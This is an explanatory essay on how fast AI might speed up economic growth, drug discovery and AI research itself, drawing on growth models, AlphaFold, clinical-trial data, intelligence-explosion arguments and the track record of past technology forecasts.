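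The example follows a single treatment. If AI also found ten times as many promising drugs, each would still need seven years of trials, but many more could become available after that. Slow trials therefore delay the first benefits of faster discovery more than they limit the eventual number of new treatments, as long as there are enough patients and money to test them all.

### Weak links

The same arithmetic applies to any process with a slow step. If two steps take equally long at first, and people then make one *a* times faster and the other *b* times faster, the speed of the whole process rises by a factor of

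2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

This is the harmonic mean of *a* and *b*. If *a* is 1,000 and *b* stays at 1, the result is 1.998, so making one step a thousand times faster doesn't quite double the overall speed. Economists use the same formula for output when production needs two equally important inputs that can't easily replace each other. They call the input that limits output a weak link.

Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks weak links, the tasks that hold back output even as others improve, will delay much of AI's effect on growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only when AI has automated the vast majority of these tasks. His main historical example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), is that American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, even though a desktop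 computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines could do some kinds of work in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. If that work accounts for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily the economy can use more of one kind of work in place of another. A value of 0.5 gives the harmonic mean. Jones and Tonetti mainly use 0.3, which makes substitution harder. The table applies their formula to software, about 2% of the American economy, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third.

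| Work done in unlimited amounts | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work | +19% | +50% | +238% |

The gain from software is small in every column. For cognitive work, the gain depends heavily on *σ*, and evidence from past automation may be a poor guide to *σ* in an economy where AI can do most office jobs.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The results are preliminary and depend on estimates of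 past automation that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Coey adds that AI systems could act as extra workers, easing the labour shortage that slows growth in the model. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to happen sooner than Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

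Coey's point about aiming research at weak links also applies to medicine. If AI made drug discovery cheap, companies would have a much stronger reason to find quicker ways to test drugs. They could remove some delays, such as slow enrolment, but would find it much harder to shorten the time a disease takes to develop.

### More hypotheses than experiments

If scientists use AI to speed up only part of their work, unfinished work should pile up at the next stage. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, found signs of this. It examined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly 7 hours a week, and that they put most of that time back into research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of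 time spent checking AI output.

The scientists estimated the 7 hours themselves, and Google sells the tools. A backlog can also be useful, since a laboratory with more ideas than it can test can choose the best. But the scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, which suggests they don't always use the extra choice to try something bold.

### AlphaFold and the structures it learned from

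AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better test of Kelly's argument because it replaced a specific kind of experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. But measuring the shape can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

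Since the 1970s, researchers have measured about 130,000 distinct structures and put them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. At $100,000 each, they would have cost $13 billion to measure. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit structures there to publish them, so the archive grew into a resource that no single laboratory could have built.

Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acids alone is hard because even a small protein could fold in about 10^47 ways, too many to try one by one. In 1994 researchers started a regular contest, CASP, in which teams predicted structures that others had measured but not yet released. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids they place close to the measured positions. The organisers treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result.

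The winning teams' average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold2 learned from the measured structures and from related proteins in different species. Related proteins help because amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are probably close in the folded protein. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

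AlphaFold predicted many protein structures accurately without a new experiment on each one, which counts against Kelly's claim that "thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data". But this was possible only because biologists had spent five decades measuring other structures. In 1985, the same program would have had far too few examples to learn from.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that biologists went on measuring structures at almost the same rate afterwards, at least until early 2024, and increasingly used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for interpreting their measurements. Hill and Stein note that specialists may prefer the work they trained for. But the predictions also have limits. AlphaFold tends to give one shape for a protein that can take several, according to ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026). This can matter a great deal in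 vaccine research, as the coronavirus spike protein showed.

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on other research using about 570,000 of the more important known proteins. Only 8% of these already had a measured structure, and AlphaFold added little information about them but a great deal about the rest. After its release, basic research on proteins without a measured structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on those with one. For example, one team studying fertilisation in zebrafish used a predicted structure to work out which sperm proteins might recognise the egg, then confirmed the idea with experiments.

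Because this is a relative increase, some of it may be research that moved from familiar to unfamiliar proteins. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) also found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2.

Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research, where chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. Their data cover only three years, vary a lot and leave out experiments that companies keep private, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The most likely explanation is that a protein's shape can help chemists design a molecule that blocks it, but they can't tell from the shape whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

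### AI-designed drugs in trials

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an analysis in which 80 to 90% of drugs designed with AI passed Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% passed Phase II. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it, which depends largely on the molecule. Phase II tests whether the drug works, which also depends on whether researchers have understood the disease.

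The Phase I result may partly reflect easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who note that most AI-designed drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. A 40% pass rate in Phase II would be higher than Norstella's 28%, but the two figures come from different samples. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between small companies' AI-assisted drugs and other drugs from similar companies. The AI-assisted drugs succeeded 75% of the time in Phase I, substantially more often than the others, but did no better in Phase II. The sample was small, and too few of the drugs had finished Phase III to judge their performance there.

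Even so, better results in Phase I would be valuable. If Phase I success rose from Norstella's 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, about 10.6% of drugs entering trials would reach the market, and companies would need to start trials of 9 drugs for each success instead of 15. Doubling Phase II success to 56% instead would help more, reducing the number to 7.5. Neither change would by itself shorten the trials of a successful drug.

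### Ways to shorten the wait

Proposals for speeding up medical research would either shorten the wait for a particular drug or mainly reduce the number of failures.

| Proposal | Effect on waiting | Effect on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel experiments and robotic laboratories | Shorten discovery but not the follow-up of patients | Small |
| Simulation | Shortens discovery where it replaces experiments | Could be large if the models are accurate |
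| Better choice of drug targets | None directly | Large, mainly in Phase II |
| Early markers of benefit | Shorten follow-up | None, and a misleading marker may hide a failure |
| Trial reform | Shortens enrolment, gaps between trials and review | Small |

What Is Future argues that an AI could run many experiments at once, for example by using robots to test large numbers of molecules. This saves time when the experiments don't depend on one another. But drug companies used such robots for years while Eroom's law continued, so testing more molecules does not guarantee more medicines.

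Researchers can also replace some experiments with models. *Organ chips* are small devices in which living human cells imitate part of an organ, and researchers are combining them with computer simulations. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75% of the cost of drug development to failures, so a model that identified harmful or useless drugs before trials could save a great deal of money. Kelly is right that researchers have to check such models against real patients, which takes time. But they may not have to repeat all of that work for every drug, just as AlphaFold's users don't have to measure the structure of every protein.

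Choosing better biological targets would mainly reduce failures in Phase II, but it could also shorten trials if the resulting drugs worked much better. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs help only a little, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. A drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs about 800 patients in total, and one that works twice as well needs only 200. A trial that enrols 50 patients a month would fill in 4 months instead of 16. The patients would still need the same length of follow-up.

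Early markers can shorten a trial's follow-up. In HIV trials, researchers could measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see who became ill. Saquinavir, the first HIV protease inhibitor, blocks an enzyme the virus needs to multiply. Regulators approved it in 1995, six years after researchers published the enzyme's structure. Hill and Stein put the usual time at 10 to 15 years and attribute the difference to faster review during the epidemic. Amodei thinks reliable markers would matter most for research on ageing, where a trial might otherwise last decades.

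A marker can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. In a large trial later, patients given either of two such drugs died more often than those given a placebo.

Trial reform is the most direct way to save time, because so much of the ten years is spent on enrolment and gaps between trials. Applied Clinical Trials suggests that AI could help companies find patients and prepare the next trial before the current one ends. Regulators can help by examining results as they arrive, as they did for the COVID-19 vaccines. But reform cannot make delayed side effects, such as the leukaemias in the Paris gene therapy trial, appear sooner.

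## Does a slow past imply a slow future?

The causes of delay in biology, computing and industry support a general argument that AI will change the world slowly. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Major technologies took decades to change the economy or daily life.
2. The main causes of the delay were not a shortage of thinking.
3. Those causes will remain when AI does much of the research.
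4. Transformative change from AI will therefore take decades.

Good evidence supports the argument. Engineers knew what electric motors could do long before most owners rebuilt their factories, and cleverer doctors could not have made the leukaemias in the Paris trial appear sooner. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of them points out that horsepower was only one part of the Industrial Revolution. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all had to change too, and plentiful machine intelligence may likewise be only one of many changes a transformation needs.

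The economist John Quiggin made an early version of the argument in a 2005 review of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, republished as *Singularity review repost* (2012). Kurzweil predicted that advances in computing would soon transform human life almost instantly. Quiggin's copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship to bring it. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), by the engineer geohot, makes much the same complaint from experience of manufacturing. Geohot writes that suppliers send the wrong part, a chip takes three months to make, and AI can't speed up the three-week boat trip from China.

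But some physical delays last only until someone thinks it worth paying to shorten them. Both writers mention a quicker option. Quiggin could have had the book flown over for roughly the price of a second copy, and geohot's company can pay for air freight.

### Fission and other fast cases

Nuclear fission is the best-known exception to the first premise. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and the United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, less than seven years later. The Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb, took about three of those years.

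Most of the Manhattan Project's difficulty was physical. A bomb needed either plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, or uranium with far more of one rare isotope than natural uranium contains. Nobody knew which method of production would work, so the project built huge plants for several methods at once. It employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, most of it spent on producing the plutonium and uranium. COVID-19 vaccine makers later saved time in a similar way, by manufacturing doses before they had trial results.

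In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse illustrate much faster progress by imagining the past century running at ten times its actual speed. In their example, the first nuclear bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of fission (dividing the actual interval by ten gives 240), and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

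However, fission was fast only by some measures. The bomb came 49 years after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. It also had a single customer, so it did not have to spread through an economy. Civilian use was slower. A reactor first fed a power grid in 1954, and nuclear power has always supplied less than a fifth of the world's electricity.

The choice of examples can make the first premise look stronger or weaker than it is. Driverless cars and gene therapy are famous partly because people waited so long for them, while people talk less about technologies that arrived quickly. Doctors were using X-rays to look at broken bones within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement in December 1895, and few people cite this as a lesson about technological change. However, a list of successful technologies leaves out fusion power, which has been in development since the 1950s and would make the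 past look slower if included. The premise seems right for changes to a whole economy, but it is too strong for a single product that a government or an industry wants urgently.

### Delays that more thinking could have shortened

The second premise holds for factories, clinical trials and the years when hardly anyone wanted virtual machines. It is less convincing for research, as the long neglect of mRNA suggests.

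The Transformer may be another example. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) relays an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could carry information across long passages of text. Attention dates from 2014 and the Transformer from 2017, so if Douglas is right, most of the gap was avoidable. Douglas has not finished the essay that makes the case, and missed opportunities are easier to see in hindsight. But ending such a delay would not have required a new factory, trial or law.

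An AI researcher that costs little to run could pursue ideas that no committee would fund. Running many copies of it would help only if they explored different ideas. Narayanan warns that scientists who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas, so AI could make herding worse. The owner of a thousand copies could assign some of them to unfashionable approaches, which is easier than persuading a thousand professors, but the copies might still share blind spots.

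Much of the delay would have remained even with better thinking. With virtual machines, for example, hard technical problems accounted for only about a third of it.

### What a huge increase in research could do

MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly dispute the third premise. They think a century of technological progress in a decade is "more likely than not" once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. They expect AI to reach that level within about twenty years, and possibly much sooner. The decade of rapid progress would begin after that, perhaps a few years later.

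Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By one estimate, the number of AI systems of a given ability that developers can run grows about 25-fold a year, because models become roughly ten times cheaper to run and available computing power grows 2.5-fold. Once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would therefore grow at closer to the AI rate.

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same growth equation that Bloom and colleagues' work suggests, with *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 2.4. For technology to advance ten times as fast, effort must first jump by a factor of

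10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5

It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because the remaining problems get harder ten times as quickly. Over ten years, the total increase is

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

In the most cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. According to the equation, that growth would produce more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

This calculation treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories, they split research effort into thinking, *C*, and physical work and equipment, *P*:

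research effort = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

If *P* stays fixed, the initial jump in *C* has to be about 3.7 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for more than that by assuming the decade would need a 10,000-fold increase in thinking, which is still far less than ten million.

The weak point is the formula itself. It implies that ten times as much thinking always yields about five times as much research, even in the same laboratories. Suppose instead that physical work is a weak link, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the same 30% share. Unlimited thinking could then multiply research effort by at most

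1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3

and the rate of progress by 3.3^0.75, or about 2.5. The two formulas fit the same present-day shares, yet one allows centuries of progress in a decade and the other allows about 25 years. No one has measured which is closer to the truth when AI does the thinking.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the problem in a footnote. They try a model in which additional researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. In that model, ten million times the research effort speeds up progress about 13-fold, but only if ideas do not get harder to find. When they consider adding the assumption that ideas do get harder to find, they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

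The better replies to this argument don't depend on the equations. Companies with more good ideas than they could test would build more laboratories, hire people to run experiments and eventually use robots. AI could also do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking to choose the most informative experiment. These changes would reduce the causes of delay, which the third premise treats as permanent. They would still take time, since someone has to build the laboratories and the first robots.

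Another reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. Fields whose research involves few physical steps do seem to move first, as AI's recent results in mathematics suggest. But a decade of excellent theorems would be transformative only if it changed how people live and work.

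### Learning from the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, defends the third premise on other grounds, arguing that AI systems become good at what they can practise and that AI companies have no record of how people perform most tasks. The internet is full of working code, but its material on negotiating or running a company is mostly descriptions of how to do it. Reed compares training on such descriptions to learning chess from commentary instead of games.

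Reed thinks simulated practice would not fill the gap, because customers' preferences may not be known to anyone until a product is on sale. An AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at its own tests but do badly outside it. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

Reed's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI could master every job within months of automating AI research. It is a weaker reason to expect this to take decades, because companies can already release a new model to hundreds of millions of people and learn from the results, though gaining practice in hospitals or factories would take longer. Reed himself thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal fifty years from now.

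Predictions based on how AI worked at the time have also gone wrong. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed in 2013 that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Developers then found methods that let machines learn without such plans.

### AI's eighty-year gestation

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because AI is not new. McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron in 1943, so the field is 83 years old. If a major technology typically takes decades to matter, most of that time may have already passed for AI.

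The start date matters a lot, as it did for driverless cars. Counting forty years from 1943 gives 1983, when AI had little effect on anyone, while counting from the Transformer gives 2057. People who expect slow change tend to start counting with recent chatbots and overlook the decades in which researchers developed neural networks and engineers built the chips, phones and data centres that AI now uses.

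People who expect rapid change can make the opposite mistake of extrapolating from the past few years. That speed depended on long preparation, which a technology invented by AI may not have. A treatment for ageing, for example, could still need its own vectors, safety trials and factories. AI has also barely begun the fifty years of deployment that Brooks describes.

A technology's long history makes rapid change possible without making it likely. Inventors built working electric motors in the 1830s, but few factories ran on them before 1900.

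### Whether AI can speed up AI research

The most disputed route to rapid change is AI that improves itself. AI research needs chips and electricity, but it doesn't require trials on patients, and companies can use their own results immediately. If most of the progress came from better software, it might not have to wait for new factories.

Eth and Davidson (2025) examine the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* For the loop to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. Otherwise, each generation improves the next by a smaller factor and the process fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the loop would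 have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

In June 2025 Patel argued in an essay that human-level AI was not close, because models could not learn continually on the job as people do. Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish" about the short term in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. On 13 November 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

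One reason is a finding by METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The other main reason is AI's recent success in mathematics. Patel thinks AI is even better suited to AI research, because companies want methods that measurably work and do not need a deep theory of why they work.

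Critics replied that someone still has to choose the right measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel proposes several, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, but claims that fast progress in one narrow field, AI research, would fix the other weaknesses.

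The analogy with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a training method may take an expensive experiment, and the method may work only in large models. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, add that even superhuman AI researchers would have to wait for ever larger experiments, and that chip factories cannot speed up without limit. They also doubt that developers can evaluate new systems fast enough to keep such a loop on course. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve and eventually level off, but say no one knows when.

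Erdil also doubts the loop, because he thinks AI research depends on computing power and real-world data as well as thought. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he called his own arguments "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for several months with little growth in computing power.

By November 2026 Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thought such an explosion was more likely than he had in 2025. When Patel (2026) questioned him and Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20% within three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil may have had a slightly different event in mind than in 2025, but his estimate had risen even though the period was much shorter.

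### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of effects

A forecast that AI will be able to do a job differs from a forecast that it will do most of that job in practice, and both differ from a forecast of economic growth. Erdil has made all three kinds. In April 2025 he expected AI to automate all remote work in about twenty years, with a 30% chance of ten or less. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he thought AI would take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. In the November 2026 debate, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

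Erdil's 2025 forecast rests on sales rather than past technologies. He estimated that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and asked when AI revenue might reach that level. He used the sales of Nvidia, whose chips run most AI, as a guide. Those sales would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years if they kept growing at the same percentage rate, but would take some 250 years if they kept rising by the same amount, about $80 billion a year.

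Erdil thought the truth lay in between, with the growth rate falling by 30% each time revenue doubled. Each doubling then takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, seven doublings take

1 + 1.43 + 1.43² + … + 1.43⁶ ≈ 26 years

instead of seven. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

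This method could overestimate the wait. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, it could replace all $20 trillion of labour while earning only $2 trillion in revenue. Erdil answered that AI would at first cost about as much as people, since each leading chip earned only about $10,000 a year, close to the world's average income per person. But Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has since fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. Even if prices fell only fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. However, harder tasks may need much more computing.

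Cheaper AI also has different effects depending on how much more of it people buy. Quiggin expressed this through the elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. When the price halves, the quantity bought rises by a factor of 2^*ε*, and total spending changes by a factor of

2^(*ε* − 1)

After ten halvings, the price of computing is about a thousandth of what it was. If *ε* is 1.2, spending on computing has quadrupled, and a growing share of the economy improves at the pace of computers. If *ε* is 0.8, spending on computing has fallen to a quarter, and the rest of the economy continues much as before, even though computing is almost free.

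Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware for AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, while the price of computing fell. At least for AI, this makes JW Mason's 2012 comment on Quiggin's post look premature. Mason thought the question was closed because the value of America's computers had risen by only 3% in ten years, although the machines had become far better. However, investors may be spending ahead of demand, so the growth in investment is better evidence of what they expect than of what customers will eventually want.

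### What would count against each view

The forecasts are easier to compare by asking what each would have trouble explaining.

| View | Forecast | Dispute with the four-step argument | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-step argument | Transformative change takes decades | None | Productivity jumps within a few years in several ordinary industries |
| Erdil | Full automation around 2040 | Accepts the delays for now, but expects explosive growth once AI has automated much of the economy | AI revenue keeps doubling every year, or AI research accelerates sharply without many more chips |
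| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of progress in a decade, after AI matches human research | Rejects premise 3 | AI reaches that level, but years later technology is advancing no faster |
| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field by 2030 | Rejects premises 2 and 3 for AI research | AI does most AI research, but models improve no faster |
| Genewein and colleagues | No date | Treats the strength of premise 3 as unknown | Almost nothing in the near term, since they allow for both acceleration and a plateau |

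Some of this evidence could arrive soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil predicts that in the same year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true, we will learn a good deal about AI's abilities, but a robot that folds laundry in a demonstration still has to become cheap and reliable enough for people to buy.

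## Turning historical delays into forecasts

Nobody can yet check a forecast of full automation in 2040, but researchers have checked many older technology forecasts. Their results show which mistakes to expect when someone uses past delays to predict when a technology will arrive.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made the grader wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

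About 45% of the forecasts passed. The experts gave their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to those of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with about 50% or less in every other field.

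The overall figure depends on how strictly one scores the forecasts. The futurist Andy Hines judged that 49% of the innovations on the same list had clearly happened and another 25% were close. It is also hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations.

Even so, Kahn and Wiener were almost certainly too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers a milder reading of this remark but thinks their second list, of "less likely" innovations, counts against it. Kahn and Wiener would have bet on those at odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1. The highest odds imply a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred were even more likely.

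Albright attributes the success in computing to steady trends that were already visible in 1967. Components were getting better and cheaper, and each fall in price let more people experiment, which helped keep the trend going. In a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Mullins cites earlier reviews that are consistent with this. They found that forecasts based on numbers did better than others, and that forecasts more than ten years ahead did worse than shorter ones.

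But a trend is useful only if it bears on the thing someone wants to predict. The falling price of a component, for example, is good evidence about products made from it. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams instead used the growth of coal production to predict the progress of all technology, which he concluded would become practically infinite by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

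Forecasts from Adams's time were no better than Kahn and Wiener's. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true. Experts were barely more accurate than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself, which is discouraging for anyone trying to forecast transformative change.

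### Cancer and horizon bias

In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, without promising a cure. In *2015: A Target Date* (Miller, 2003), he said researchers would eliminate some cancers and turn others into chronic diseases that people live with, like diabetes.

Von Eschenbach based his case on exponential growth. A penny that doubles every day is worth only 64 cents after a week but more than $5 million by day 30, and he thought knowledge of cancer was already past the slow early weeks. His evidence was the number of research papers on cancer, which had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. Over 32 years, that growth gives a doubling time of

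32 / log₂(1,500,000 / 130,000) ≈ 9 years

At this rate, the 12 years left before 2015 would bring only one and a third more doublings. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how close researchers are to preventing deaths.

Two years later a senator asked what it would take to reach the goal by 2010 instead. In *Director's Update*, von Eschenbach (2005) answered that another $4.2 billion over five years could speed up progress but might not achieve the whole goal by then.

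Cancer killed 595,930 Americans in 2015, about 4,200 more than the year before, although the age-adjusted death rate fell by 1.7% (CDC, *Mortality in the United States, 2015*). In 1986, the National Cancer Institute had set a goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000, which it missed (Friedman, 2009, *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control*). *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Lara and Hershman, 2026) reports that the rate has fallen by 34% since 1991, saving 4.8 million lives. That is a great achievement, but the 1986 goal has still not been met, 26 years after its deadline.

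Officials set goals partly to motivate people, so a missed goal is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a missed forecast. But von Eschenbach also said "We can do this by 2015", which is a forecast.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar attributes mistakes like this to what he calls horizon bias. In *The Horizon Bias in Human Innovation* (Project Syndicate, 2020), he argues that people who understand a problem well enough to picture a solution tend to believe that the solution is close. In the 1990s Judah Folkman found that he could shrink tumours in mice by cutting off their blood supply, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that Folkman would cure cancer in two years. Two years later Watson admitted he had been wrong and predicted that Folkman would need another two. The main drug to come from the work modestly extends some patients' lives.

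Agar explains the disappointment by arguing that a near-cure can be far from a cure. An army is beaten once it has lost 99% of its soldiers, but a tumour can grow back from the 1% of cells that resisted the treatment.

Agar picked cases in which the optimists were wrong, but one of them is more mixed than he suggests. In the 1940s Sidney Farber gave children with leukaemia a new kind of drug and produced remissions that soon ended. Today about nine in ten children with the most common form of leukaemia survive for at least five years, and their treatment includes a drug from the same family. People who saw Farber's results and expected a cure expected it too soon, but they were largely right about where treatment was heading. Horizon bias is a reason to expect delay, but Agar does not measure it, so a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of years.

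### When forecasters expected too little

*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but gives computers and wireless telephony as exceptions. AI has recently been another exception.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers might train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Her model, Bio Anchors, used the human brain as a partial guide to how much computing power such a system might need, then compared that with how much developers could afford in each future year. The model counted better algorithms as extra computing power because they let developers do more with the same chips. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

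If developers need *G* times as much effective computing as they have, and the amount they have grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is

*T* = log *G* / log *g*

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected *g*, the yearly growth factor, to be about 3.6, but it was actually 10.7. Closing a trillionfold gap would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Cotra's full model is more elaborate than this calculation. Tom Davidson's later version originally gave 2043, and gives 2030 with the corrected numbers.

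Most of the error came from one input. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, then lowered its estimate because she thought progress on a broader task would be slower. She wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on this input than on any other. She had also treated it as a single number instead of a range, which helps explain why she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

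Astral Codex Ten calls the forecast twenty years too late. That verdict depends partly on when AGI will arrive, which people still disagree about. The error in the input is much better established, and correcting it alone would have moved the forecast date a long way.

Groups of forecasters have made similar mistakes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the results of the first 38 questions to be settled. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual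 results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

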